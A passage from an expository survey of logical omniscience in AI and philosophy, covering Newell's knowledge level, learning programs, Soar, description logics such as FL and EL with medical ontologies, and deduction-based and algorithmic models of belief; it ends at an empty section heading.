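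Newell gave examples of predictions that work at the knowledge level and predictions that fail. One can safely predict that a man will find the way to the bedroom in his own house, and that a person who knows arithmetic will be able to add a column of numbers. It is not safe to predict that someone will remember a telephone number he has just looked up, or that a student who has had a few minutes with some new axioms will know what follows from them. The student has too little time to make the inferences. Remembering the telephone number requires no inference, but the prediction fails because people forget and a knowledge-level agent does not. The knowledge-level approximation therefore assumes perfect memory as well as perfect reasoning.

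In everyday life, people allow for forgetting, don't expect anyone to have seen the remote consequences of a fact, and expect less of a person under stress. Newell called descriptions that make these allowances mixed models. He admitted that they are untidy and include no good way to determine exactly which inferences a person will make, apart from imagining oneself in that person's place. But he thought they often predict better than the pure knowledge level does.

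Engineers use mixed models too, when they say that one memory inside a program "has" some knowledge and that a message passes it to another. This lets them specify a part before they have designed it. They must eventually replace each of these descriptions with an ordinary program, or they will have explained an intelligent system by assuming smaller intelligent systems inside it.

Newell also relied on a narrower standard than closure, apparently without noticing the difference. Programmers sometimes say that a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it does not know about repeated positions. Newell took them to mean that the program, with its present procedures and data, would never arrive at the right move however long it ran. The Planner version of the robot could learn that parcels are not going by the stairs without ever concluding that the lift is working. It would then know that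 the lift is working by closure but not by the programmers' standard. The two standards agree only when an agent's own procedures can eventually derive everything that follows.

### Is "approximation" just an excuse?

Newell conceded that calling a theory an approximation can look like "a general purpose dodge", since it could excuse any failure. He thought the symbol level answered this objection. By 1980 AI researchers had models of how agents search and retrieve that could explain why a knowledge-level prediction failed.

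This is a good answer for a system whose program is available. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 inferences a second and has two seconds to choose a route. We should predict the rational choice if the proof it needs turns up within 500 inferences, and predict that the robot will miss the proof if it takes 50,000. Anyone can check both predictions, so calling the account an approximation does not make it compatible with every outcome.

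The answer is weaker for people. Newell recommended the knowledge level for them because their internal workings were so poorly understood. When a strong chess player blunders, an observer can say either that she lacked some knowledge or that she had it and failed to access it. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, counts a stupid chess move among the data that cast doubt on omniscience, along with remarks such as "I don't know the 12th digit of pi". He warns that the data are only the move and the remark, and that it is already theory to say a person gives less than full credence to some necessary truth.

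Newell's theory fits the blunder whether the player lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to access it, which is a weakness. An observer could reduce this weakness by giving her another ten minutes and no new information. If she then finds the right move, she had the knowledge but had not accessed it at first. Newell did not propose this test, but his distinction between knowledge and access suggests it.

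### Stalnaker's objection

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who himself models belief with possible worlds, made a different complaint in his 1991 paper *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I*. He rejected the idea that omniscience is a harmless simplification, because computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". An agent that already knows every consequence of its information has nothing to work out by computing. In Stalnaker's view, a theorist who ignores computation leaves out an activity essential to being rational.

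A defender of Newell can reply that he accounted for computation at the symbol level and used the knowledge level to describe what the computation achieves when it goes well. This reply seems sufficient for most of what the robot does. An observer can predict that it will take the stairs without mentioning the inferences that led it there.

But some actions have no purpose except to compute. A shopkeeper uses a calculator to work out what a customer owes. The prices and the rules of arithmetic imply the total, so at the knowledge level she already knows it, and using the calculator would bring her no closer to any goal. The theory therefore wrongly predicts that she will not use it, whereas in the case of the princess it makes no prediction. The same problem arises with a robot that stops to plan its route.

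Newell partly acknowledged this. He held that knowledge in his sense concerns the agent's environment, not its reasoning, and added in a note that an agent needs symbols for its own internal states to control its processing. A mixed model can therefore explain the shopkeeper, but it does so by dropping the assumption that she knows the total, so closure contributes nothing to the explanation. Stalnaker's objection succeeds against the knowledge level as a theory of how an agent should think, but does little to undermine its use in predicting what a competent agent will do.

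### Gaining knowledge and getting faster

Newell's distinction proved useful in the study of machine learning. Thomas Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a complete rewriting of a paper from 1986, used it to separate programs that gain knowledge from programs that only become faster. He started from the programmers' standard. To find out what a program knows, imagine that it has unlimited time and memory before each action, and ascribe whatever knowledge makes its behaviour rational. A program learns at the knowledge level if this description changes over time. Dietterich also asked whether an observer could use the principle of rationality to predict the program's behaviour. The two questions together give three classes of learning program:

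| Example | Does it gain knowledge? | Is it predictable at the knowledge level? | Dietterich's name for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-to-stack | No | Yes | Symbol-level learning |
| Prolog | Yes | Yes | Determined knowledge-level learning |
| ID3 | Yes | No | Non-determined knowledge-level learning |

The safe-to-stack program decides whether it is safe to put one object on top of another. It begins with a general theory from which it can slowly prove the answer for any pair. Its trainer then shows it that an object of volume 3 and density 2 can safely go on one of volume 5 and density 4. The program proves from its theory why this is safe (the objects weigh 6 and 20), and keeps the rule that x can go on y if x's volume times its density is less than y's. From then on it answers much faster. With unlimited time it would have given the same answers before the lesson, so it has gained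 no knowledge.

Prolog gains knowledge when a user types in a new fact. Given that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it can answer that Socrates is mortal but cannot show that Homer is. Once the user adds that Homer is a man, it can show that Homer is mortal too. An observer who knows what the user typed can predict each answer by logic.

ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan, learns to classify objects from examples. Suppose the first example is a small red square labelled "pretty". ID3 then classifies everything as pretty, including large black circles. After a second example, a large black square labelled "ugly", it classifies red things as pretty and black things as ugly, so large black circles are now ugly. The two examples support a rule about size equally well. To predict that ID3 will use colour instead, one has to look at the symbol level, where ID3 searches for the smallest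 decision tree that fits the examples and chooses arbitrarily between trees of equal size.

Dietterich used these classes to settle a dispute. Some researchers had praised programs like the safe-to-stack one for making "justified" generalisations, and criticised programs like ID3 for generalising without justification. He pointed out that the safe-to-stack program can justify its rule only because its theory already implies the rule. A program that learns something truly new cannot justify it that way. Its designers can aim for a weaker guarantee, such as Leslie Valiant's 1984 criterion that a learner should very probably end up approximately right, given certain assumptions about its environment.

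The definition has some odd results. Dietterich showed that a deterministic program with no outside input can never gain knowledge, because whatever it works out later was already within its reach. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who spends a year alone in a room and finds a fast way to factor large numbers has learned nothing, although she can now read other people's encrypted messages.

Whether a program gains knowledge can also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. LEX, a program that solves integrals, learns rules of thumb about which method to try. LEX as a whole only gets faster, because with unlimited time it could already solve every integral its methods can solve. But the part that recommends methods does gain knowledge, because it starts out unable to recommend any. Both descriptions are correct, but neither is very useful unless one specifies which system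 it describes.

### Measuring Soar against the knowledge level

Newell spent much of the 1980s on Soar, a general problem-solving program that he built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (1989), Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird proposed that a system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system, meaning the degree to which it uses the knowledge it has. By this definition, a thermostat that always acts correctly on the one fact it has would be perfectly intelligent. They treated generality, the range of goals and knowledge that a system can handle, as a separate quality.

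Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, add this to working memory". It can retrieve a piece of knowledge in three ways, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- A single rule supplies it.
- Several rules supply it together, within one round in which every rule that matches takes effect.
- No round of rules supplies it. Soar then sets up a subgoal and searches for it step by step.

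The search is slow, but with enough resources it can retrieve anything that the system knows. After a successful search, Soar stores the result as a new rule, which its designers call chunking. In the Eight Puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles into order, Soar may have no stored preference between two moves. It tries both in a subgoal, finds that one is better, and stores that preference so that it can choose at once in similar positions. Nothing has changed at the knowledge level, and Dietterich noted that chunking by itself produces only symbol-level learning. But Soar now behaves more like an agent that has all its knowledge available.

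Rosenbloom and colleagues concluded that Soar deals adequately with knowledge of how to act, but that significant questions remained about its knowledge of past events and of facts. For example, if Soar sees the nonsense word "gaf" on a list and learns it by copying it in a subgoal, chunking produces a rule that has "gaf" among its conditions. That rule can retrieve the word only when the word is already in working memory, so it can't help Soar recall the list later. Soar has to build the word from letters it can already retrieve, so that the new rule does not depend on having just seen "gaf". Knowledge that takes one line to state at the knowledge level thus required an elaborate strategy at the symbol level.

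Soar's designers assessed their own program but gave no numerical measure of how close it comes to the ideal. They named the relation between Soar's mechanisms and the principle of rationality as the most important thing still missing. Their analysis is more convincing as a way to locate particular failures to access knowledge than as evidence that Soar was generally intelligent.

### Marr's levels and Dennett's stance

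Two other well-known schemes resemble Newell's. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, distinguished three levels at which one has to understand an information-processing device, and illustrated them with a cash register in his book *Vision* (1982). The level of computational theory covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because a customer should pay the same total whatever order the goods go through in. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, for instance with decimal digits, from right to left, carrying where necessary. The level of hardware covers the wheels or transistors.

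Marr's computational theory, like the knowledge level, leaves out the method of calculation. But Marr applied it to single components with fixed tasks, such as finding edges in an image, so he did not need to suppose that the component has goals or makes choices. A computational theory also specifies a definite output for each input, whereas Newell's principle often leaves the action open. Finally, a computational theory avoids the problem of omniscience. Addition covers infinitely many sums, more than a real register has digits for, but saying that the register adds does not imply that it knows them all. The problem does arise for Newell, because he made knowledge the medium of a whole agent.

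The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closer to Newell's position. From 1971 he argued that one can predict a chess computer from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational player that wants to win. He called the last of these the intentional stance. Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to characterise exactly the same class of systems and that both gave rationality the same central role. Their approaches to idealisation are also alike, since Dennett would begin by assuming perfect rationality and lower his expectations as the evidence required.

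Newell listed several differences between Dennett's account and his own. Dennett did not discuss knowledge as such, gave no technical analysis of his basic notions, and did not work out how the intentional description reduces to a program. The most important difference was that Dennett left the levels "in the eye" of the observer, whereas Newell held that they are part of the world.

Newell's definition supports only part of that claim. It may be a fact about a system that *some* ascription of knowledge and goals makes its behaviour predictable, but the definition does not always determine which ascription is right. In an example from Dietterich, a cat named Garfield opens the refrigerator and eats everything inside. He may be hungry, or he may believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it. Dietterich would use the observer's own knowledge of the world to choose the more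 plausible explanation. Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* granted that the patterns an observer finds in behaviour can be real, but it also accepted that two observers might ascribe different beliefs to the same agent with no deeper fact to settle who was right.

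## Limiting the language so that every consequence can be computed

Newell treated deductive closure as an approximation that real agents often fail to match. Ron Brachman and Hector Levesque, colleagues at the Fairchild laboratory in California, wanted at least one component of an agent to match it exactly. They proposed storing the agent's knowledge in a language so weak that a program could always determine, in reasonable time, whether a statement follows from that knowledge.

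Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, explained the need for timely answers with the example of a robot that must know whether it is raining, or where its umbrella is, before it can act. The robot sends such questions to a component that stores its knowledge base and works out what follows from it. If the component gets stuck on a hard proof, the robot can't act. A mathematician with an open problem might leave a theorem prover running for months, but the robot can't wait that long.

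Even faster provers take too long on some questions. Engineers could stop the prover after a fixed time and have it answer "unknown". Levesque and Brachman disliked this because nobody could then predict the answers from the meaning of the stored statements without also knowing the details of the prover. They preferred to limit what the knowledge base can contain. Some knowledge can no longer be stored, but the component can answer every question exactly.

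### What a language can leave unsaid

Mathematicians use first-order logic to describe infinite collections. An agent's surroundings are usually finite, and Levesque and Brachman argued that logic is useful there mainly because it can leave details unspecified. For example, "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" leaves open which of them it is, and "Bill has a male cousin" does not identify the cousin. Such gaps can force a reasoner to consider several possibilities.

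An ordinary database might list csc248 and csc373 as the computer science courses. If users assume that the list is complete and that different names stand for different courses, the list leaves no gaps, and a program can count the entries and answer "two". Now suppose we learn that csc148 or csc149, or both, also belong to the department, and that csc373 is its only course with an odd number. That rules out csc149, so csc148 must be the extra course, and there are three in total. But a program can't get this answer by counting entries, and the database has no way to store the "or".

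There is a trade-off between expressiveness and tractability. The more a language can leave unsaid, the harder it generally is to compute its consequences. Levesque and Brachman placed databases near the tractable end and full first-order logic at the expressive end. They didn't think any one position was best.

### Classifying descriptions by hand

The clearest evidence for the trade-off came from frames, which are structured descriptions of a type of thing, such as "a person with at least one child, all of whose sons are lawyers". One description subsumes another if anything that fits the second must, by definition, also fit the first. For example, "person" subsumes "person with at least two children". Classifying a set of descriptions means finding which ones subsume others.

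Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, compared two small languages, FL⁻ and FL. Both start from undefined words such as "delivery", and from roles, which relate one thing to another, such as "item" or "child". FL⁻ has three operators:

- (AND c d) describes whatever is both a c and a d.
- (SOME r) describes whatever has at least one r.
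- (ALL r c) describes whatever has only c's as its r's, including things with no r at all.

FL adds (RESTR r c), which narrows a role. For example, (RESTR child male) means "son".

A dispatcher might define three kinds of delivery in FL⁻:

| Name | Definition |
|---|---|
| Loaded delivery | (AND delivery (SOME item)) |
| Fragile delivery | (AND delivery (ALL item fragile)) |
| Urgent glass delivery | (AND (AND delivery urgent) (SOME item) (ALL item fragile) (ALL item glass)) |

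To test whether description a subsumes description b, Brachman and Levesque's algorithm does the following:

1. It removes nested ANDs, so the urgent glass delivery becomes a plain list of five components.
2. It merges ALLs that share a role. The last two components become (ALL item (AND fragile glass)).
3. It looks in b for a match to each component of a. An undefined word or a SOME must appear in b as it stands. An (ALL r x) needs an (ALL r y) in b such that x subsumes y, which the algorithm checks by calling itself.

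"Fragile delivery" subsumes "urgent glass delivery" because each of its two components has a match. The word "delivery" appears in both descriptions, and "fragile" subsumes (AND fragile glass). "Loaded delivery" also subsumes "urgent glass delivery", since both components of "loaded delivery" appear in the urgent glass delivery's list. Neither "loaded delivery" nor "fragile delivery" subsumes the other. An empty delivery counts as fragile, because it has no item that isn't fragile, but it is not loaded. The finished hierarchy has "delivery" at the top, the loaded and fragile kinds below it, and the urgent glass kind below both.

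Brachman and Levesque proved that this algorithm always gives the right answer, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the descriptions' length. An agent that stores only FL⁻ descriptions can therefore have full closure over such questions.

### Why one more operator makes the problem hard

FL looks almost as simple as FL⁻, and it has neither "or" nor "not". But suppose the dispatcher uses RESTR to describe a delivery in two ways:

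- Every item that has a label is fragile: (ALL (RESTR item (SOME label)) fragile).
- Every item whose labels are all red is fragile: (ALL (RESTR item (ALL label red)) fragile).

It follows that every item is fragile. An item with a label is fragile by the first description. An item without one has no label that isn't red, so it is fragile by the second. No single component of the description gives this conclusion, so the matching algorithm would not find it. The reasoner has to establish that the two conditions cover every possible item and then consider each case. With several such choices, the number of cases multiplies.

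Brachman and Levesque used this hidden "or" to translate any question about propositional consequence into FL. They turned a sentence into the description of an object whose parts stand for the rows of a truth table, and required a mark on every part where the sentence is false. The robot's statements p and "p implies q" are both true only in row 1, so their joint description requires marks on rows 2, 3 and 4. The description for q requires marks only on rows 2 and 4. Any object that fits the joint description therefore fits the description for q, so the description for q subsumes the joint description, just as q follows from the two statements. The translation stays short because RESTR picks out the rows by a condition instead of listing them. A fast test for subsumption in FL would thus give a fast test for propositional consequence, which makes subsumption in FL co-NP-hard.

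They called this sudden change a "computational cliff". Other additions that looked just as dangerous were harmless. They reported that one can add both minimum numbers and chains of roles to FL⁻, enough to describe "a person with at least two grandchildren", and still test subsumption in polynomial time. A designer therefore has to prove that subsumption in a language is tractable, and even experts got this wrong. The designers of KANDOR, a deliberately small language, claimed that subsumption in it took polynomial time, but Nebel (1988) proved that it is intractable.

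### From KL-ONE to medical terminologies

No procedure can decide every question of subsumption in KL-ONE, Brachman's earlier system. Schmidt-Schauß (1988), in *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable*, traced this to an operator called the role value map, which can require two chains of roles to lead to the same things. For instance, it can describe someone whose children's teachers are exactly their neighbours' friends. Such requirements work like equations between strings of symbols. Schmidt-Schauß showed that a subsumption test could determine whether one equation follows from others in the algebraic structures called groups, and mathematicians had proved in the 1950s that no procedure can do that in general. If each role can have only one filler, as "mother" does, the problem becomes decidable.

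Languages of this family are now called description logics. In *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (2026), Lakemeyer and Levesque described them as perhaps the most prominent example of limiting the language. They contrasted them with work by a much smaller community that keeps the language and weakens belief.

By the early 2000s, research on general terminologies had mainly turned to very expressive languages, according to *Polynomial Time Reasoning in a Description Logic with Existential Restrictions, GCI Axioms* (Brandt, 2004). The return to small languages began with EL, which has AND and an operator for "has some r that is a c", but no ALL. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) compared EL with FL₀, which has only AND and ALL. FL₀ becomes intractable once definitions can refer to other definitions, even without circularity, while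 EL stays tractable even when a knowledge base also contains general rules of the form "every C is a D".

The medical terminology SNOMED CT has a definition that shows how EL works. As *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) reports, it equates "disorder of the endocrine system" with "disease whose finding site is some structure of the endocrine system". Say that a terminologist adds two statements:

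- Thyroiditis is a disease whose finding site is some thyroid gland.
- Every thyroid gland is a structure of the endocrine system.

A reasoner combines them to conclude that thyroiditis is a disease whose finding site is some structure of the endocrine system. Thyroiditis therefore meets the definition of a disorder of the endocrine system, although nobody entered that fact.

The reasoner first gives every longer description its own name. Each new conclusion then has the form "every A is a B" or "every A has some r that is a B". With 1,000 names and ten roles, there are at most 11 million such conclusions, so the reasoner can keep adding them, without ever splitting into cases, until nothing new follows.

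Baader and colleagues showed that adding nearly any other standard operator to EL makes subsumption intractable. The problem usually becomes EXPTIME-complete, which means that no polynomial procedure exists even if P equals NP. Baader, Brandt and Lutz found in *Pushing the EL Envelope Further* that even adding symmetric roles, which always hold in both directions, as "is married to" does, has this effect.

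Still, EL covers a lot of practical work. OWL, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard language for publishing terminologies (or "ontologies") on the web, has an official version based on EL, called OWL EL. Klinov and Parsia (2013), in *Consequence-based Reasoning for Lightweight Description Logics*, recalled that in 2009 a reasoner of this kind classified all of GALEN, a large medical ontology, in a few seconds.

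### Doyle and Patil's objection

In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991), Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected that a restricted language only moves the hard reasoning to its users. They drew on experience with NIKL, a descendant of KL-ONE, and listed many ordinary concepts that NIKL could not define. For instance, a legally employable person in the United States is someone of employable age who is a citizen *or* a legal immigrant, and essential hypertension is high blood pressure that is *not* due to any of several known causes.

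A user who needs such a concept has to enter it as a bare name, and the classifier can't work out what belongs under it. When researchers rebuilt ABEL, a program that diagnosed acid-base and electrolyte disorders, in NIKL, the system could classify fewer than a third of the concepts. ABEL had shared some tools with XPLAIN, a program that explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis. Both needed to represent causes, which NIKL did not support well. Their programmers invented different workarounds, so the new versions were no longer compatible.

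Doyle and Patil also rejected worst-case time as the measure of a good system. NIKL's classifier took exponential time in the worst case but was quick in practice, partly because its knowledge bases contained so many bare names. A robot could also interrupt a slow query, as a person can. They wanted designers to maximise expected utility instead, meaning the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

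Suppose a restricted system can express 40 of every 100 questions and always answers those promptly, while an expressive system answers 99 and gets stuck on one. If each answer adds one unit and getting stuck subtracts c units, the restricted system scores 40 and the expressive system 99 − c. The expressive system is better when c is less than 59. Under a worst-case standard, the restricted system is better whatever c is. That standard could be right for a machine that keeps a patient alive, but it is hard to justify for a program that helps to organise a library.

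### What the defenders replied

In *A Semantics and Complete Algorithm for Subsumption in the CLASSIC Description Logic* (1994), Borgida and Patel-Schneider asked how users of an incomplete reasoner could know which inferences it would draw, which they need to know if they are building a larger system on top of it. Users do know which inferences a complete reasoner will draw, but if its language is expressive, nobody can predict when it will run for an unreasonable time. Their own system, CLASSIC, used a limited language, and AT&T was already using the system commercially.

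CLASSIC missed some inferences from descriptions that mentioned particular individuals, because these descriptions could again contain an implicit "or". Borgida and Patel-Schneider slightly changed what such descriptions mean and proved that the program draws every inference that the new meaning allows. This gave users a precise account of what the program would conclude, as Levesque and Brachman had asked, though critics could say that it fitted the meaning to the program.

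Later experience supports parts of both positions. Reasoners such as HermiT and Pellet handle versions of OWL with terrible worst-case running times, yet usually finish on the ontologies people actually write. That supports Doyle and Patil's doubts about worst-case time, but not Doyle and Patil's tolerance of missed inferences, because these reasoners are designed to be complete. EL's success in medicine supports the defenders of limited languages, especially since ABEL was a medical program. Doyle and Patil wanted to tell a classifier that a disease of part of an organ is a disease of the organ, and an extended EL can express this while remaining tractable. It still can't define essential hypertension, because it has no "not".

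### Doing the costly work in advance

A hard inference also matters less if an agent has to make it only once. Knowledge compilation converts a knowledge base, before anyone asks a question, into an equivalent form that is quick to query. The delivery robot might know three things:

- The goods lift or the passenger lift is working.
- If the goods lift is working, parcels arrive on time.
- If the passenger lift is working, parcels arrive on time.

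Resolving the first statement with the second gives "the passenger lift is working or parcels arrive on time". Resolving that with the third gives "parcels arrive on time". The compiler can then discard every clause this makes redundant, leaving "the goods lift or the passenger lift is working" and "parcels arrive on time". Logicians call these the prime implicates of the knowledge base, meaning the clauses that follow from it but would no longer follow if shortened.

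To check whether a new clause follows, the robot only has to look for one of the two in it, unless the clause is true in every row anyway. "Parcels arrive on time or it is raining" follows because it contains the second, while "The goods lift is working" doesn't follow because it contains neither. The robot considered both lifts once, during compilation, and doesn't need to again. In Newell's terms, its knowledge is the same, but accessing it now takes less computation.

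If compilation takes an hour and cuts each query from two seconds to a hundredth of a second, it saves time overall after about 1,810 queries. But the robot may have to repeat some of the compilation whenever it learns something. If it finds that the passenger lift has failed, the list must then include "the goods lift is working". Some knowledge bases also have exponentially many prime implicates. In the 1990s Bart Selman and Henry Kautz gave strong evidence that no other compiled form can be both compact and fast to query in every case.

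Compilation therefore suits knowledge that changes slowly and that many people consult. Classification is a form of compilation because, as Doyle and Patil noted, it records every subsumption in advance so that a later query only has to follow a path through the hierarchy. SNOMED CT's publisher distributes the inferred hierarchy with each release, so hospital software can look up the fact that thyroiditis is an endocrine disorder without running a reasoner.

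### Current use, including with language models

Healthcare systems use description logics to group diseases by type or severity and to detect contradictions in patient records and in definitions, according to *A Review of Ontology-Driven Big Data Analytics in Healthcare* (2025). The review still lists the computational demands of reasoning over large ontologies as a challenge, along with continual changes in medical knowledge.

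Researchers have also begun to combine these systems with language models. *Language Models as Ontology Encoders* (2025) and *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) both work with EL ontologies, the first because EL balances expressiveness against efficient reasoning. EL also lets researchers check a model's answer to any subsumption question, because a conventional reasoner can compute the correct one.

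*Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* addresses how to search SNOMED CT for a phrase it does not contain. A reasoner can't solve this problem alone, because it can place a new concept only after someone has described it in the terminology's own words. A language model can suggest where an unfamiliar phrase belongs, but if the suggestion is wrong, the reasoner will derive every consequence of the mistake.

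## Knowledge as what the agent's own procedure can derive

Levesque and Brachman restricted the language in which an agent stores its knowledge so that it could work out everything that follows. Other theorists left the language unrestricted and gave up closure, the assumption that an agent knows everything its knowledge implies. In their view, an agent knows only what its own inference procedure derives, so a robot that never combines two of its statements does not know what they jointly imply. This removes logical omniscience, because real procedures miss many consequences. But the theorist then has to describe the procedure, and an exact description may just be a copy of the agent's program.

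### A base set and some rules

Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, represented an agent by an initial set of beliefs, called the base set, and a process that applies rules to derive some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. The agent believes the base set and everything it can derive by applying its rules any number of times. Beliefs, unlike knowledge, may be false, but the problem of closure is the same for both.

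Suppose the delivery robot's base set contains p, "the lift is out of order", and "p implies q", where q is "parcels go by the stairs". It has two rules:

- From A and B, infer "A and B".
- From "A and B", infer A, and also B.

The robot believes "p and (p implies q)" and infinitely many longer statements of this kind. But its rules only join statements with "and" or take them apart, so it never derives q. It needs modus ponens to do that, the rule for inferring B from A and "A implies B".

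The deduction model explains ignorance by a missing rule, which doesn't fit every case. Cherniak's Jones believes that a = b and that b = c but cannot say whether a = c, although he makes inferences of this form every day. If we leave the rule out of his description, we wrongly predict that he never makes such inferences, and if we include it, we wrongly predict that he makes this one. In the model, an agent with modus ponens believes the last statement in a chain of a million conditionals as soon as it believes the first. In *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, Duc classed Konolige's model as a logic of implicit belief because the agent still has to infer much of what it supposedly believes.

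In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, Rasmussen (2015) presented an argument, which he credited to Jens Christian Bjerring and Mark Jago, that no rules can give an agent all the easy consequences of its beliefs without also giving it the hard ones. Every long proof consists of easy steps. If an agent believes the premises of a proof but not its conclusion, then at some step it believes the inputs but not the output, so it has missed an easy consequence.

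Rasmussen concluded that a theory must not assume that an agent's knowledge is closed under any rule, but must allow that an agent with the premises, the rule and enough resources can infer the conclusion. He thought only a theory that represents reasoning as a process could do both.

### One inference at a time

Active logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis first developed as "step-logic", gives the agent a clock. At each time step the agent applies its rules once to what it already believes, and it gets the results at the next step. Suppose the robot has modus ponens and also believes "q implies r", where r is "parcels arrive late". At step 0 it believes p and the two conditionals. It comes to believe q at step 1 and r at step 2. If a customer asks at step 1 whether the parcel will be late, the robot doesn't know yet.

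An active-logic agent's beliefs include the current time, so it can notice a deadline approaching and stop thinking. If it finds both p and "not p" among its beliefs, it can drop them before it has inferred much from them. In the possible-worlds model, by contrast, an agent with inconsistent information counts as knowing everything.

In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, Duc proposed that the laws of such a logic should take this general form: if an agent knows the premises and thinks hard enough, it will know the conclusion. Knowing the premises is not enough by itself. Duc's early logic did not record which inferences the agent makes or how long they take. Rasmussen's does, by assigning each rule a number of time units. If removing a double negation takes one unit, modus ponens two, and joining statements with "and" one, then an agent that knows "not not p"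 and "p implies q" can know "p and q" after four units.

Rasmussen had to assume that the agent never forgets and that its surroundings do not change while it thinks. The first assumption rules out Jones again, because his two premises are never in short-term memory together.

### Yes, No or a question mark

Agents can also reach conclusions by looking things up, doing arithmetic or searching a game tree. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi therefore allowed the procedure to be any algorithm. They divided an agent's state into an algorithm and the data it works on. Given a statement φ, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ exactly when the algorithm returns "Yes". "No" means the agent does not know φ, and "?" means the agent cannot work out whether it knows φ.

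Halpern and colleagues kept the possible-worlds definition of knowledge as a separate notion, implicit knowledge, and used it to judge the agent's algorithm. An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows φ, and "No" only when the agent does not. A sound algorithm's "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct, but it may be useless, because an algorithm that always answers "?" is also sound. A complete algorithm never answers "?". If the algorithm is sound and complete, the agent's algorithmic and implicit knowledge are the same. Halpern and colleagues conceded that if the algorithm is unsound, a "Yes" indicates only belief.

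Suppose we ask an agent whether 8633 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The agent divides by successive primes, starting from 2. A composite number always has a prime factor no greater than its square root, which is about 92.9 here, so the agent needs to try at most the 24 primes from 2 to 89. We also give it a work budget, the amount of computation it may use. With a budget of 20 divisions, it gets as far as 71, finds no factor and answers "?". With 24, it reaches 89, finds that 8633 = 89 × 97 and answers "Yes".

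The agent implicitly knew the answer from the start, because it follows from arithmetic. Whether the agent has algorithmic knowledge of it depends on the budget and the order of the divisions. The table compares this agent with one that tries the same 24 primes in descending order, starting from 89.

| Agent | 8633 = 89 × 97 | 8634 = 2 × 3 × 1439 | 8629 (prime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest prime first, budget 20 | ? | Yes, after 1 division | ? |
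| Smallest prime first, budget 24 | Yes, after 24 | Yes, after 1 | No, after 24 |
| Largest prime first, budget 20 | Yes, after 1 | ? | ? |

The agent in the last row knows that 8633 is composite but not that 8634 is, although 8634 is even. At the knowledge level all three agents know the same arithmetic, and Newell would attribute the difference to access. Halpern and colleagues treat it as a difference in what the agents explicitly know, which is more useful for predicting their answers. The theory can now also handle the eavesdropper who must factor a large number. If a cipher depends on the product of two 300-digit primes, trial division would take at least 10²⁹⁶ steps, so it returns "?" under any realistic budget.

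But we cannot credit an agent with knowledge just because it could run an algorithm that happens to give the right answer. If one algorithm always answers "Yes" and another always answers "No", one of them is right about 8633. The agent could run either, but it doesn't know which to use. Halpern and colleagues therefore counted only the algorithm that is part of the agent's current state. This also separates knowing how from knowing that. An expert and a novice at blackjack may have the same data, because they have seen the same cards, but the expert has a better algorithm. The boundary between data and algorithm is partly a matter of choice, since a decryption key could count as data or as part of the decryption procedure.

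### What an agent can see without effort

A budget of 20 divisions is arbitrary, and a principled limit would be better. In *A computational model of belief*, Kaplan and Schubert (2000) based theirs on how people ordinarily describe what they know. People asked whether 12 is prime, or whether Copenhagen is north of Rome, will usually say that they already knew the answer, even if they had never considered the question. If asked whether 97 is prime, most would say that they had to work it out. Kaplan and Schubert counted as beliefs only what an agent can see to be true without conscious effort, given what it has learned.

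They represented this ability as a "belief machine" with two operations. TELL gives the machine a new statement, which it may accept or refuse, and ASK answers a query with yes or no in finite time. The machine can store its information in any form. An agent can also reason outside the machine, for instance by testing 97 for factors, and its beliefs change when it then TELLs the machine the result.

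Kaplan and Schubert wanted to know when one agent can predict another's beliefs by simulation. Suppose we know that Mary believes certain statements. We TELL them to a fresh machine like hers and ASK it about something else, and if it answers yes, we conclude that she believes that too. They proved that this always gives a correct conclusion if the machine meets three conditions:

- Telling it something it already believes does not change what it believes.
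- For any state it can reach, some finite list of statements would give a fresh machine the same beliefs, without making it retract anything along the way.
- The order of such a list makes no difference.

The first condition excludes the most obvious way of limiting effort. For example, a machine might apply modus ponens only once per query. If Mary's machine has learned p, "p implies q" and "q implies r", it answers yes to q but no to r, which would take two applications. We know that Mary believes q as well as the three statements her machine learned, so we TELL all four to our copy of the machine. The copy then derives r in one application and answers yes, so we wrongly conclude that Mary believes r.

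Kaplan and Schubert give an example of a machine that meets the conditions. It stores clauses and, in the simplest case, answers yes to a new clause if that clause contains a stored one. If it is told p and "not-p or q", it answers yes to "p or r" and no to q, so it is another agent that believes p and "p implies q" without believing q.

Kaplan and Schubert's method assumes that everyone has the same machine, so people's beliefs differ only because they have learned different things. This assumption is accurate for identical robots, and Kaplan and Schubert thought it a reasonable first approximation for people. It seems doubtful, though, for skills such as chess, in which an expert can see at a glance what a novice has to work out.

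### Stating how long an answer takes

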